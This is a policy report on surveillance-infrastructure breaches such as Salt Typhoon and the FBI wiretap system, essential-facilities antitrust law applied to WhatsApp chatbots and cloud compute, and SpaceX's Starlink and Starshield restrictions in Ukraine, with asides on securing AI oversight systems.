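In a joint statement published by CISA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said the hackers stole call records, compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, and copied some information that American investigators had requested under court orders. The copied information could be lists of the numbers under surveillance, the intercepted material, or both. Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets' phone numbers* (2026) reports that investigators found breaches of the lawful-intercept systems and that this access let the hackers target the candidates' calls. The joint statement does not confirm that the hackers used those systems to listen to the calls.

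According to the FCC, the hackers exploited publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses. They do not seem to have entered through the wiretap systems. Without CALEA, they could still have stolen call records, which carriers keep for billing. But a list of court-ordered wiretaps would be far more valuable, because it could show the Chinese government which of its agents the FBI was watching.

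It is also unclear whether the carriers have removed the intruders completely. The FCC acknowledged in November 2025 that attackers were still exploiting some of the vulnerabilities involved.

A report that CISA commissioned in 2022 warned the government of "major structural vulnerabilities" in the country's telephone networks, but the agency withheld it for four years. Senator Ron Wyden has argued that publishing it would have given Congress time to prevent the hacks, though that may be optimistic. Former officials told Gallagher that the hackers used one weakness from the report, in an old protocol that links telephone networks, for early reconnaissance but not to break in.

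Surveillance data is also at risk once it reaches the government. On 17 February 2026 the FBI began investigating abnormal activity in a system that stores data on whom the bureau's targets call and who calls them. The system held no recordings, but the intruders obtained targets' telephone numbers, according to Nextgov/FCW's sources. The FBI said the intruders gained access through a third party. Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a 'Major Incident'* (2026) reported that the system also contained personal information about people under investigation. Press reports linked the breach to China, though Nextgov/FCW could not confirm the link.

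In early December the New York Times reported that hackers tied to China had probably also entered sensitive CIA and FBI networks with an advanced AI hacking tool, according to Political Wire's *China Hacked Several U.S. Agencies* (2026). The account does not indicate that they reached wiretap systems, but such tools make any store of secrets harder to defend.

### A security duty, adopted and withdrawn

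Section 105 of CALEA requires carriers to ensure that interceptions within their "switching premises" happen only with legal authority. In December 2024 the FCC's chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, proposed reading this as a general duty to keep intruders out (Benton Institute, *Chairwoman Rosenworcel Announces Agency Action*). The commission adopted the ruling on 15 January 2025, five days before the change of administration. It warned carriers that they were unlikely to meet this duty without basic precautions such as changing default passwords, fixing known flaws and requiring a second proof of identity at login. An accompanying proposal would have required communications companies to write and maintain plans for managing security risks.

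Three trade associations asked the FCC to reconsider, and on 20 November 2025 it withdrew both the ruling and the proposal by two votes to one. The new majority argued that Section 105 covers switching premises, whereas the ruling covered whole networks. It also argued that the section does not protect stored records, because interception means capturing a communication as it travels, and that the FCC can enforce CALEA only through formal rules, which require public comment first.

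These readings of the text are reasonable, but the policy argument is weaker. The majority held that the ruling did not address the actual threat, yet it also said the hackers had used known flaws and avoidable weaknesses, which the listed precautions are meant to fix. It preferred voluntary cooperation, under which carriers had promised to make repairs faster, tighten access controls and share more information. Much of its evidence that this was working came from the trade associations that had asked for the reversal. In USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025), they welcomed the decision and argued that carriers need agility against complex threats. The dissenting commissioner replied in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (2025) that the hack had shown how few incentives companies have to fix such vulnerabilities.

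In August 2026 the House Select Committee on the CCP published *Stranger Pings*, which found that three Chinese state-owned carriers still had extensive unregulated operations in the United States, even though the FCC had denied or revoked their telecommunications licences.

In September, Senators Mark Warner and Ted Cruz introduced the *Telecommunications Cybersecurity and Resilience Act* (2026). It would set up a working group to write security practices and a network of independent assessors to certify the companies that follow them. Both the practices and the certification would be voluntary (The Record, *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks*), so the carriers with the worst security could decline to take part. The *Secure American Communications Act*, from Senator Wyden's office, would instead set binding rules, with annual tests and outside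 audits. The prospects for cybersecurity legislation in general were poor by 18 November, when Democrats boycotted a Senate committee meeting and left the fate of several bipartisan bills uncertain, according to *Senate Republicans advance FCC nominee, slate of cyber bills* (Johnson, 2026).

### Is an inspection point worth the risk?

Security researchers have long objected that a built-in way to inspect a network is also a target. Spinellis notes in *A Phone Exchange Rootkit* that Matt Blaze and Steven Bellovin both drew this conclusion from the Greek case. A spy who breaks into such a facility can reach any customer, instead of having to defeat each victim's defences separately. The law also requires taps to be unobtrusive so that criminals won't notice them, and this secrecy adds to the danger because the victims of illegal taps won't notice them either.

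Law enforcement's basic reply is that a court order is useless if nobody can carry it out, and that criminals will move to services the police can't tap. In a 2014 speech, James Comey, then the FBI's director, accepted that adversaries will exploit any vulnerability they find, but argued that designing interception in from the start is safer than improvising it when an order arrives.

The Greek case counts against that reply, because Ericsson designed interception in from the start, but the record-keeping came as a separate product that Vodafone hadn't bought. The American government's own advice also weakens the reply. In December 2024 CISA urged senior officials and politicians to use end-to-end encrypted messaging, which can't be read through a carrier's wiretap. Still, the objection doesn't show that every inspection point is a mistake, because the harm from a break-in depends on what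 the intruder finds there.

AI oversight could have the same problem on a larger scale. Inspection systems at Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone would cover most rented computing, and a break-in at one could expose a large share of it. If inspectors could read customers' servers, an intruder could copy the models on them and the conversations of everyone using those models. If the same system could stop a customer's work, the intruder could do that too. Having chips report their location, as some proposals would require, would create similar targets at chip companies. Inspection and shutdown should therefore be separate systems, with different staff and credentials.

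The most effective protection is to collect less. Police often need the words of a call, but a regulator looking for a large undeclared training run could start with the customer's identity, the number of chips and the hours used. Cloud companies already keep these records for billing. Reporting them would create a second copy that could be stolen, but it would not open a new way into the customer's servers. The regulator would still need authority to inspect particular developers more closely, because these records cannot show whether a training run is dangerous. The FBI breach shows that records can do harm even without content, because a list of targets is itself secret. A regulator should therefore keep its list of the few customers it suspects separate from its routine reports on all large customers.

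Where inspectors do need content, splitting the key can stop any one organisation or thief from reading it alone. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for this in 1979. Suppose the key to some encrypted records is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph. The cloud company, the regulator and a court each receive one point on the line. Any two of them can draw the line and find the key, but one point alone is compatible with every possible key. To require three points instead of two, the method uses a parabola instead of a line.

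This protects stored records well, as long as the holders don't keep their points on the same cloud. It would not have helped in Athens, where the intruders copied unencrypted calls as they passed through the switches. A cloud inspection system that reads a running model could have the same weakness.

Independent audits are the best remedy for that kind of abuse, though they can only detect it. Bellovin (2007), in *The Greek Cellphone Tapping Scandal*, named logging and process as the first lesson of the case. An auditor who regularly compared the taps running in Vodafone's switches with the court orders the company had received might have found the illegal ones within weeks. The auditor would have had to examine the switches directly, because the intruders' software hid its activity from Vodafone's own staff. The equivalent for AI is to match every use of an inspection system against an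 authorisation, using logs that the cloud company cannot alter. Under Wyden's proposal, each carrier would hire its own auditor, which would give the auditor a reason to please the carrier. A regulator could avoid this by choosing the auditor and making the company pay for the audit.

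## Essential-facilities cases, from a railway bridge to cloud computing

No American statute requires cloud companies to serve everyone, so an AI developer refused service would need another legal basis for access. Competition law may offer one, because courts can sometimes order a monopolist that controls an essential facility to let its rivals use it. The US Supreme Court first did so in 1912, over the river crossings at St. Louis, but American judges have since become very reluctant to issue such orders. European authorities are more willing, and in June 2026 they ordered Meta to readmit rival AI chatbots to WhatsApp. In both the US and Europe, the right mainly protects competition, so it does little for regulators or auditors.

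### The American cases

In the early twentieth century, 24 railways met at St. Louis, but none ran through it, so they had to use one of two bridges or a ferry to get freight across the Mississippi. A group of railways called the Terminal Railroad Association had bought all three, and an outsider could join only if every owner agreed. The government asked the Supreme Court to break up the group. In *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association* (1912), the Court instead told the owners to admit other railways on fair terms. The owners had to negotiate those terms with their competitors and faced a break-up if they failed to agree (Guggenberger, 2021, *The Essential Facilities Doctrine in the Digital Economy*).

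The justices conceded that the owners might not have used their full power against outsiders. The owners broke the law by combining crossings that should have competed with each other. *Terminal Railroad* is therefore a weaker precedent for requiring a company to share a facility it built by itself.

*Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States* (1973) concerned a single company, which sold electricity in 465 towns in Minnesota and the Dakotas and owned the transmission lines that reached them. When its local franchises expired, a few towns decided to run their own distribution systems. They still needed power from outside, but Otter Tail refused to sell it to them wholesale or to carry power they bought elsewhere. The Supreme Court held, by four votes to three, that the company had illegally used its lines to protect its local monopolies, and upheld an order requiring it to sell and carry the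 power. Otter Tail argued that it answered to the federal power regulator and not to antitrust courts. The majority disagreed, partly because the regulator had no authority to make the company carry other suppliers' electricity.

Neither opinion used the term "essential facilities". According to Guggenberger, a federal appeals court first relied on the doctrine by name in 1977, in a dispute over which football teams could play in a Washington stadium. The best-known version of the test comes from *MCI Communications Corp. v. AT&T* (1983), in which the Seventh Circuit appeals court required a plaintiff to show:

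1. control of the essential facility by a monopolist;
2. a competitor's inability to duplicate it practically or reasonably;
3. denial of its use to a competitor;
4. the feasibility of providing it.

MCI sold long-distance service and needed AT&T's local lines to reach its customers' offices. AT&T had a monopoly on those lines, and MCI could not practically lay its own to every office. AT&T refused to connect MCI even though doing so was technically simple. MCI won its claim over this refusal, but the judges ordered a new trial on damages. In 1985, eleven years after MCI sued, a second jury cut its award from $600 million to about $38 million, before the automatic tripling under antitrust law.

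A refusal to deal can also be illegal without proof that the thing refused is essential. One company owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen, Colorado, and for years it sold a joint ticket with Highlands, the owner of the fourth. It ended the arrangement in 1978 and then refused to sell Highlands its lift tickets even at the full retail price. Highlands' share of Aspen's skiers fell from 20.5% in the 1976–77 season to 11% four years later. A jury awarded Highlands $2.5 million, again tripled, and the trial judge ordered the company to bring back the joint ticket for three years. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict in *Aspen Skiing Co. v. Aspen Highlands Skiing Corp.* (1985), saying in a footnote that it did not need to consider the essential facilities doctrine. Nachbar (2023), in *Essential Facilities and the Law of the Hammer*, attributes the result to the company's decisions to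 abandon a long-standing arrangement and turn down sales at its own retail price.

The retreat came in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). Verizon had been late in filling competitors' orders for the parts of its local network that the Telecommunications Act of 1996 required it to share. Regulators had already made it pay $13 million. A law firm that bought its telephone service from one of those competitors sued Verizon under antitrust law as well, and lost. Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion gave several reasons for caution:

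- A company that must share what it builds has less reason to build it, and a rival that can borrow has less reason to build its own.
- Judges would have to set prices and terms, which they do badly.
- Making competitors negotiate with each other can help them collude.
- Regulators were already supervising Verizon, so an antitrust case would add little.

Scalia placed *Aspen* at or near the outer boundary of liability. The ski company had given up a business it had entered voluntarily, which suggested that it wanted to hurt a rival. Verizon had never sold these services voluntarily, so its reluctance was weak evidence of its motives. Scalia added that the Court had never recognised the essential facilities doctrine and had no need to adopt or reject it now. Lower courts can therefore still apply the *MCI* test, but Nachbar notes that plaintiffs seldom win.

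### The European cases

European law forbids a company to abuse a dominant position, under Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Oscar Bronner, who published a small Austrian daily called *Der Standard*, relied on that ban to seek access to the country's only national home-delivery network for newspapers. It belonged to Mediaprint, a much larger newspaper group. Bronner offered to pay. In 1998 the European Court of Justice held that Mediaprint's refusal would be an abuse only if:

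- it was likely to eliminate all competition from Bronner in the market for daily newspapers;
- Mediaprint had no objective justification for it;
- home delivery through the network was indispensable to Bronner's business, with no actual or potential substitute.

Bronner could not meet the last condition because readers could also get newspapers by post or from shops and kiosks. The judges considered it irrelevant that *Der Standard* was too small to support its own delivery network. Bronner had to show that even a publisher of Mediaprint's size could not have run a second network at a profit, which a small company will rarely be able to prove.

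Later judgments made access easier to win. *Microsoft v. Commission* (2007) concerned Microsoft's refusal to give Sun Microsystems and other makers of server software the technical information they needed to make their products work smoothly with Windows computers. The EU's second-highest court upheld a €497 million fine and an order to disclose the information. It held that the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, had to show only a risk to effective competition, not that every rival would disappear. According to the Commission, Microsoft kept charging unreasonable prices for the information until October 2007, three and a half years after the order. A further penalty for that delay ended up at €860 million.

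*Bronner* also does not apply to every refusal. A briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance (2025) gives two exceptions from earlier cases. One is when a dominant company destroys the asset, as Lithuania's state railway did when it tore up a stretch of track. The other is when the dispute is over how the company integrates a service rather than over access itself.

The Court of Justice added an exception on 25 February 2025, in a case about Android Auto, Google's system for showing phone apps on a car's dashboard. The energy company Enel X wanted its app for finding charging points to work with Android Auto. Google refused, and the Italian competition authority (AGCM) fined it about €102 million. The Court held that access need not be indispensable when the owner built a platform for other companies to use, so Enel X's claim could succeed even though drivers could still open its app on their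 phones. Google could justify a refusal by showing that the app would endanger the platform's security or integrity, or that compatibility was technically impossible. Otherwise it had to make the app work within a reasonable time, and could ask for an appropriate payment.

### Meta and the rival chatbots on WhatsApp

Meta, which owns WhatsApp, provides an interface that connects businesses' systems to the app for tasks such as sending order updates. AI companies used the same interface to offer chatbots inside WhatsApp. The EU's competition commissioner named ChatGPT, Perplexity and the smaller Luzia and Poke in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (Ribera, 2026). On 15 October 2025 Meta changed its terms to ban general-purpose AI assistants, but kept its own, Meta AI, on the app. The ban applied immediately to new chatbots, while existing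 ones had until 15 January 2026 to leave.

The Italian authority, which was already investigating how Meta had built Meta AI into WhatsApp, acted first. On 24 December it ordered Meta to suspend the new terms while the case continued (AGCM, *A576*, 2025). Meta called the decision "fundamentally flawed" and said chatbots strained systems it had not designed for them, GDN Online reported.

The European Commission had opened a case covering the rest of the European Economic Area on 4 December and sent Meta formal objections in February. On 4 March Meta let rival assistants back onto WhatsApp for a fee. In April the Commission took the preliminary view that the fee had the same effect as the ban, and extended its case to Italy, according to the European Commission's *Commission sends Meta fresh charge sheet on possible interim measures*. In May Meta offered a month of free access, according to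 Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*. The Italian authority closed its own case after the Commission's extension, as Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Meta* reported on 8 June.

That did not satisfy the Commission, which on 9 June gave Meta five working days to restore the free access that rivals had before the ban (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). Disobeying could cost Meta up to 10% of its annual turnover, plus daily penalties. The order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, whichever comes first. It is only the second of its kind since the Commission's present powers took effect in 2004, according to Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point*.

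Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to its lawyers, Slaughter and May. An appeal does not suspend such an order unless the court agrees. On 20 October the Commission published its full decision, in which it rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified the ban and that the fee had restored real access (MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*). The main investigation was still open then and has no deadline.

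WhatsApp is a weak chokepoint for some of these companies. A person who wants ChatGPT can open its own app in seconds, so OpenAI would struggle to meet *Bronner*'s indispensability condition. Luzia, a Spanish assistant, has a better claim because it grew through WhatsApp, which has more than 37 million users in Italy, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. The Commission's case depends heavily on Meta having opened the interface to other companies and then closed it. The law firm Steptoe considers an abuse easier to prove when a company withdraws access than when it never gave any. In the blog post *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*, escadas reaches a similar conclusion from the *Android Auto* judgment, because Meta built its business interface for others to use.

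This approach gives companies a reason never to open a platform. American law has the same side effect, since the Supreme Court held a company liable in *Aspen* for ending a partnership but excused one in *Trinko* that had never wanted a partnership.

Meta's most reasonable complaint is about price. The Straits Times reported in *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026) that Meta called the order "regulatory overreach" that would let OpenAI and other very large companies use for free a service that European businesses pay for. The Commission avoided calculating a fair price by restoring the old price of zero. This makes sense as a temporary measure, but it would be harder to defend permanently if chatbots send far more messages than shops and airlines do.

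The General Court may also take a stricter view of urgency. In 2001 the Commission ordered the data company IMS Health to share its system for organising pharmaceutical sales data. According to Steptoe, the court suspended that order within months because it doubted the legal reasoning and the claim that the harm would be irreparable, and the Commission eventually withdrew the order.

### A cloud provider turns down an AI developer

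Suppose a start-up asks the largest cloud provider for a year's use of 50,000 of its newest chips to train an AI model. The provider, which builds competing models, refuses.

In an American court, the start-up would probably lose on the first element of the *MCI* test. Amazon, the largest provider, has only about a quarter of the world cloud market, and American courts rarely find that a company with less than half of a market has a monopoly. Adding Microsoft's and Google's shares would help only if the three had agreed to refuse the start-up, which would make a much stronger case, close to *Terminal Railroad*. The start-up could argue for a narrower market, such as very large clusters of new chips that are available this year, but even Google, the largest owner of AI compute, holds only about a quarter of that compute.

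It is harder to say whether the start-up could reasonably duplicate the facility. Building a data centre costs billions of dollars and is slow, although Elon Musk's xAI said it built the first version of its Colossus data centre in 122 days in 2024, inside an existing factory. OpenAI and Anthropic became leading developers on rented compute. Newer firms such as CoreWeave have entered the market, and SpaceX now leases capacity to a rival AI developer. A judge who saw this evidence would probably conclude that the start-up had alternatives, unless it could show that every supplier had turned it down or was sold out for a year or more.

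The start-up would easily prove a denial to a competitor if the provider refused outright. Denial would be harder to prove if the provider offered access at an unaffordable price or put the start-up at the back of the queue. The Commission treated Meta's fee as a ban, but in 2009 the US Supreme Court rejected a claim that a telephone company had squeezed rivals with high wholesale prices and low retail ones.

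The start-up may struggle to prove feasibility even though the provider rents out chips every day. According to Guggenberger, a later Seventh Circuit decision counts every legitimate business reason for refusing under this element, and a lack of spare chips is a good reason. A general chip shortage is therefore both the start-up's best evidence that it has no alternative and the provider's best reason for refusing.

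Even if the start-up proved all four elements, *Trinko* would still be an obstacle, because this provider had never agreed to serve it. One of the opinion's reasons for caution does not apply, since no regulator supervises access to the cloud, but its concern about investment applies fully to companies that spend tens of billions of dollars a year on data centres.

The claim would be stronger, and closer to *Aspen*, if the provider had hosted the start-up for three years and then taken a loss to evict it in the month the start-up's model overtook the provider's own. The start-up would still need to prove monopoly power. Its best route might be a 1992 case in which the Supreme Court let independent repair firms sue Kodak for withholding parts for Kodak copiers. Nobody else could supply those parts, so Kodak could have a monopoly of them despite facing plenty of competition in copiers. A start-up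 that had written its software for chips only one cloud offers could make the same argument about those chips. Lower courts have mostly confined the Kodak ruling to sellers that changed their policy after customers had committed themselves, and an eviction would be such a change.

In Europe, the start-up would again first have to show that the provider has market power, and findings of dominance below a 40% market share are very rare. If it did, the result would depend on which precedent applied. Under *Bronner*, it would have to show that even a company as large as the provider could not profitably build a second cloud. Microsoft and Google have each built one, so the claim would fail. The start-up could more easily meet the condition about eliminating competition, particularly in the softer form allowed by the *Microsoft* judgment, because a model that arrives a year late may be obsolete.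 The provider would cite the same chip shortage as in the American case as its justification.

*Android Auto* would probably remove the indispensability condition for a public cloud, which is clearly built for others to use. But a court could reasonably find that a provider built the chips it reserves for its own models for itself, and apply *Bronner* to them. The provider would then have a reason to label as many chips as possible "internal". Whether the provider is dominant would still decide most European cases. If one provider's share rose to half the market, a European claim over rented capacity could well succeed where an American one would fail.

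Both legal systems filter claims by market share, which is a poor measure of the harm a cutoff can do. A provider with a quarter of the market can set a developer back months by suspending service halfway through a training run. The law also offers little protection where the supply chain has the fewest suppliers. The chip manufacturer TSMC does not compete with its customers by designing chips for sale or training models. If it refused to make a designer's chips, the *MCI* test would not apply, because the test covers only a denial to a competitor.

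### Should courts revive the doctrine?

Guggenberger wants American courts to apply the essential-facilities doctrine to online platforms that control access to a market, and argues that the usual objections rest on myths, including the theory that a monopolist can collect its profit only once. Suppose customers will pay $100 for an AI service that needs $20 of computing. A cloud monopolist's own model adds $40 in other costs, so it earns $40 on each sale. A rival's model adds only $30. The monopolist could charge that rival almost $70 for the computing and earn nearly $50, more than it would make by shutting the rival out. On this theory, a monopolist that refuses to deal usually has an innocent reason, and courts should not intervene.

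Guggenberger calls this "an exception turned rule". The arithmetic covers only one sale at a time, but a monopolist may give up some profit to stop a customer from becoming a threat later. That danger is realistic in AI, where a developer with enough revenue can design chips and build data centres. It then no longer needs the cloud company and may start to compete with it.

In 2020, Democrats on the House antitrust subcommittee and a group of Republicans each published a report endorsing access to essential facilities. Congress did not pass bills from 2021 that would have given companies rights to connect to large platforms.

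Nachbar objects that the doctrine is "too useful to be useful". American law forbids a monopolist to act anticompetitively, so a court should ask why the monopolist refused access. The *MCI* test omits that question and is mainly about how badly the rival needs the facility. If courts added the reason for the refusal as a fifth element, they would be applying ordinary monopolisation law and would not need a separate doctrine. Nachbar would keep mandatory access as a remedy once a court has found a violation on other grounds.

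The leading antitrust treatise, which Phillip Areeda began and Herbert Hovenkamp continued, goes further and recommends abandoning the doctrine. Erik Hovenkamp takes a middle position. He is more willing to hold a platform liable when its refusal to share extends its power into a neighbouring market than when it does not. Under his approach, a cloud company that withheld chips from rival model developers could be liable.

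Nachbar also doubts that courts can manage access well. When the FCC made AT&T open its network to data services, the FCC spent years defining the connections, even though the telephone network changed slowly by today's standards. This objection is weaker for cloud computing than for social networks in one respect, because cloud providers rent out standard units at published prices. A judge could therefore compare the start-up's terms with those of other customers. In a shortage, though, the judge would have to decide whose order to cancel, and the case law offers no guidance on that.

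On balance, Nachbar has the better reading of American law, and Guggenberger has the better argument about incentives. Both support legislation, because after *Trinko* a lower court is unlikely to order access to data centres on its own. The EU has begun to legislate this kind of access. On 16 July 2026 the Commission used the Digital Markets Act, which imposes fixed duties on the largest platforms, to order Google to give rival AI assistants equal access to Android features. Google has until August 2027 to carry out most of the measures, according to Hausfeld. Steptoe says none of the Act's fixed duties fitted the WhatsApp dispute, so the Commission had to argue that case under Article 102.

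### Rivals, auditors and researchers

Giving rivals access to cloud computing can help AI oversight indirectly. If a cloud company can't shut out competing developers, more of them survive, and a regulator that has trouble with one can turn to others. Fair access also makes it harder for a provider to refuse a rival for commercial reasons and call it a safety measure.

The essential-facilities doctrine would not help an outside auditor who wanted to test a provider's model, or a university researcher who needed the provider's chips to study one. Nachbar notes that the American doctrine covers only refusals to competitors, and an auditor does not compete with the company it examines. A firm that sells safety testing might qualify if the provider sold a similar service, but its claim would be about lost business and would give it no right to inspect anything. European law is somewhat more flexible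 about who can complain, though the Commission would still have to show harm to competition.

A competition authority also cannot easily take account of danger. The June order covers every general-purpose assistant, and the Commission did not ask which were safe. Meta can presumably still enforce whatever rules on misuse its old terms contained. *Android Auto* lets a platform refuse an app that threatens the platform's own security, but a model that could help someone make a weapon might do no harm to the rented server it runs on. Access rights thus bring back the old conflict in telephone service between serving everyone and refusing dangerous customers.

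A court could treat public safety as a legitimate reason for a provider to refuse access. It would then have to decide whether safety was the provider's real reason. The best evidence would be a policy that the provider published before the dispute and also applies to its own models.

Auditors and researchers need a statute that names them. The EU's Digital Services Act already names researchers who study social networks and search engines. Once vetted by a national regulator, they can demand data from any platform with more than 45 million users in the EU. They must show that their project concerns a risk to society, but they do not have to prove that the platform is a monopoly or that they compete with it.

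## Starlink and Starshield in Ukraine, 2022 to 2026

Ukraine's army buys satellite service from SpaceX and does not compete with it, so competition law gives it no claim to a connection. It relies instead on contracts, some of which other governments signed and pay for. Since 2022 its soldiers have used Starlink to command units, direct artillery and steer drones. In that time SpaceX has withheld the service near Crimea, had a worldwide outage caused by a software failure, and cut off Russian soldiers at Ukraine's request. In October 2026 a speed limit hampered the drones that protect Ukrainian cities, and American officials contradicted each other about who was responsible.

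### How SpaceX can limit a terminal

Older communications satellites orbit about 35,800 km above the equator. A command to a drone has to travel up to the satellite and back down, and so does the picture the drone sends back, which takes almost half a second in total. A drone flying at 200 km/h covers about 27 metres in that time. Starlink's satellites orbit at roughly 550 km, which cuts the delay to a few hundredths of a second, so a pilot hundreds of kilometres away can steer by live video.

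A satellite that low passes out of view within minutes. The user's dish, or terminal, has to keep switching to new satellites on a schedule that SpaceX's network sends it. The terminal also works out its own position and identifies itself to the network with a built-in digital key. SpaceX can therefore refuse or limit service in four ways:

- by account, as in October 2022, when about 1,300 terminals that Ukraine had obtained through a British company went dark over unpaid bills;
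- by terminal, with a whitelist or a list of blocked devices;
- by location, because the network divides the ground into hexagonal cells and SpaceX can switch each one off;
- by speed, by dropping any terminal that moves faster than its service plan allows.

All four are crude tools in a war. Soldiers capture each other's terminals, and smugglers open accounts through third countries. A boundary drawn along the front line soon goes out of date, and in October 2022 Ukrainian units advancing into liberated areas reported losing their connections. A speed limit that stops attack drones also stops the drones sent to intercept them. SpaceX can see a terminal's location and speed, but not which side its user is on unless somebody tells it.

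Starshield, the government version, frees some users from these limits. *Zelensky says Musk-owned satellite system throttled again* (Ravid, 2026) reports that Ukraine gets it through an agreement with the US government and uses it to fly reconnaissance drones and intercept attack drones. *Starshield systems are owned and controlled by the US government* (Mukhina, 2026) explains that ordinary Starlink on a drone stops working at about 160 km/h, so faster drones need Starshield. The Starshield service in Ukraine still runs over SpaceX's commercial satellites. SpaceX also uses the name for separate satellites that it builds for the US government to own.

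### Viasat, Crimea and Kherson

About an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, hackers attacked the KA-SAT satellite network, owned by the American company Viasat. They entered through a badly configured remote-access system and reached the management network, which could send commands to every modem. This let them overwrite part of the memory in customers' modems without needing access to the satellite, and tens of thousands of modems across Europe stopped working. A Ukrainian cybersecurity official called it a huge loss of communications at the very start of the war, and a manufacturer in Germany lost remote contact with 5,800 wind turbines. The United States, Britain and the European Union later blamed Russia.

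Two days later Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's minister for digital transformation, asked Elon Musk on Twitter for Starlink. Musk replied within hours that the service was on, and the first terminals arrived on 28 February. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, later said that the company treated the tweet as permission to operate. This informal arrangement saved weeks when Ukraine had little time, but it left it unclear what SpaceX had promised.

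In September 2022, Ukraine wanted to use Starlink to steer boats full of explosives into the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. Musk refused a request to activate coverage near the coast. He said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war, and that American sanctions barred it from serving Crimea without government approval. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk stated that he had ordered engineers to switch off coverage there, but Isaacson later corrected this, saying that coverage had not been on.

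Reuters reported a more serious case on 25 July 2025. In late September 2022, as Ukrainian troops advanced in the south, Musk told a senior engineer to cut coverage in areas that included parts of the Kherson region, according to three people familiar with the order. At least 100 terminals lost service. A Ukrainian official said that troops lost contact with surveillance drones and that an attempt to surround Russian forces at Beryslav stalled. Ukraine retook the town in November 2022. SpaceX called the Reuters report inaccurate.

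If Reuters' sources are right, losing coverage in Kherson was worse than never having it in Crimea. Commanders can plan without coverage they have never had, but the troops near Beryslav had planned an operation that relied on a link that then disappeared.

In June 2023 the Pentagon began paying for part of Ukraine's Starlink service under a contract. This should have moved such decisions from one executive to a government, but a government can also exploit Ukraine's dependence on the service. In February 2025 Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting Ukraine off while pressing it for a minerals deal. Musk denied the report, and the service continued.

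Ukraine also lost Starlink by accident. On 24 July 2025 the network failed worldwide for about two and a half hours. SpaceX blamed the internal software that runs its core network. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, said the service was down along the entire front and crews had to fly without video. The software was a single point of failure in a network that could easily withstand the loss of any one of its thousands of satellites.

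### The whitelist of February 2026

Russian soldiers had been using smuggled Starlink terminals since at least early 2024. By January 2026 they were mounting the terminals on attack drones, which let pilots in Russia steer the drones by live video deep inside Ukraine. The link is hard to jam from the ground because the terminal's antenna points at the sky. Fedorov, the new defence minister, asked SpaceX for help.

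SpaceX first imposed a speed limit, which Ukrainian officials put at about 75 km/h. That was too slow for most winged drones, including Ukraine's own. The whitelist followed in the first week of February. Civilians registered their terminals at public service centres, companies did so online, and the armed forces used a separate military channel. SpaceX then disconnected every terminal in Ukraine that was not on the list. Some Ukrainian units lost service too, because they had not yet registered terminals that volunteers had bought for them.

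Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist in military communications who was advising Fedorov, said that Russian command had collapsed along the front. Other evidence supports a weaker version of this claim. Ukraine retook 201 square kilometres between 11 and 15 February, according to an Agence France-Presse analysis of maps from the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. This was Ukraine's fastest gain since its 2023 offensive, and the institute judged that the counterattacks were probably exploiting Russia's loss of Starlink. A Russian deputy defence minister said that the cutoff had not affected Russia's drone operations.

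The whitelist probably helped, but nobody has separated its effect from that of other events that week. The Russian government was slowing Telegram, a messaging app its soldiers also relied on, and Ukraine may have already planned some of the attacks. The area retaken was only about 0.03% of the country.

This is the best example so far of a satellite chokepoint being used to control who gets service. It worked because Ukraine's government knew who its own users were and SpaceX did not. As with the Wire Act's disconnection letters, a public authority decided who should lose service and the company cut them off. The same arrangement could work for rented computing if a regulator kept a list of approved customers, although a country at war can tolerate mistakes that a peacetime regulator could not. A Ukrainian unit with an unregistered terminal had only an improvised way to get its service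 back.

A whitelist is also a tempting target. Ukrainian hackers set up a fake registration service, and Russian soldiers who hoped to reconnect gave it the identifiers and positions of their terminals. A Russian agent who gained access to the real list could have done similar damage to Ukraine.

### Eleven days in October

By autumn 2026, the American and Ukrainian governments were quarrelling over Ukraine's strikes on Russian oil refineries. President Trump blamed the strikes for high energy prices before the midterm elections, though experts mainly blamed the war with Iran, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026). At a meeting in Miami on 9 October, American envoys complained that Ukraine had ignored repeated requests to stop, and four days later Starshield slowed.

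- 13 October: Overnight and without warning, Starshield terminals on fast-moving vehicles and drones lost their connections. Troops had to cancel combat missions, according to The Record's *Ukraine says Elon Musk's Starshield service restored after restrictions disrupted drone missions*.
- 14 October: Beskrestnov reported that terminals worked only up to 100 miles an hour, or about 160 km/h. The limit ruled out jet-powered drones, The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026) noted. The defence ministry said that connections had improved below that speed.
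- 15 October: A ministry source said that Starshield was fully operational again, according to Meduza's *Starlink service for Ukraine's military fully resumes* (2026). Another person in the ministry told Reuters that moving terminals worked, but only up to 160 km/h.
- 17 October: President Volodymyr Zelensky said that the restrictions continued, as reported by Ravid (2026), in *Zelensky says Musk-owned satellite system still restricted in Ukraine*.
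- 23 October: Zelensky told the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, that the limits remained. Trump had given assurances about the service by then, according to Meduza's *Zelensky says speed restrictions remain on Starlink and its military version, Starshield* (2026).
- 24 October: Zelensky said that both services were back to their earlier speeds, and gave public attention some of the credit. Defence Minister Yevhenii Khmara confirmed the return to normal speed in RFE/RL's *Starlink Speed Restored, Says Ukrainian Defense Minister*.

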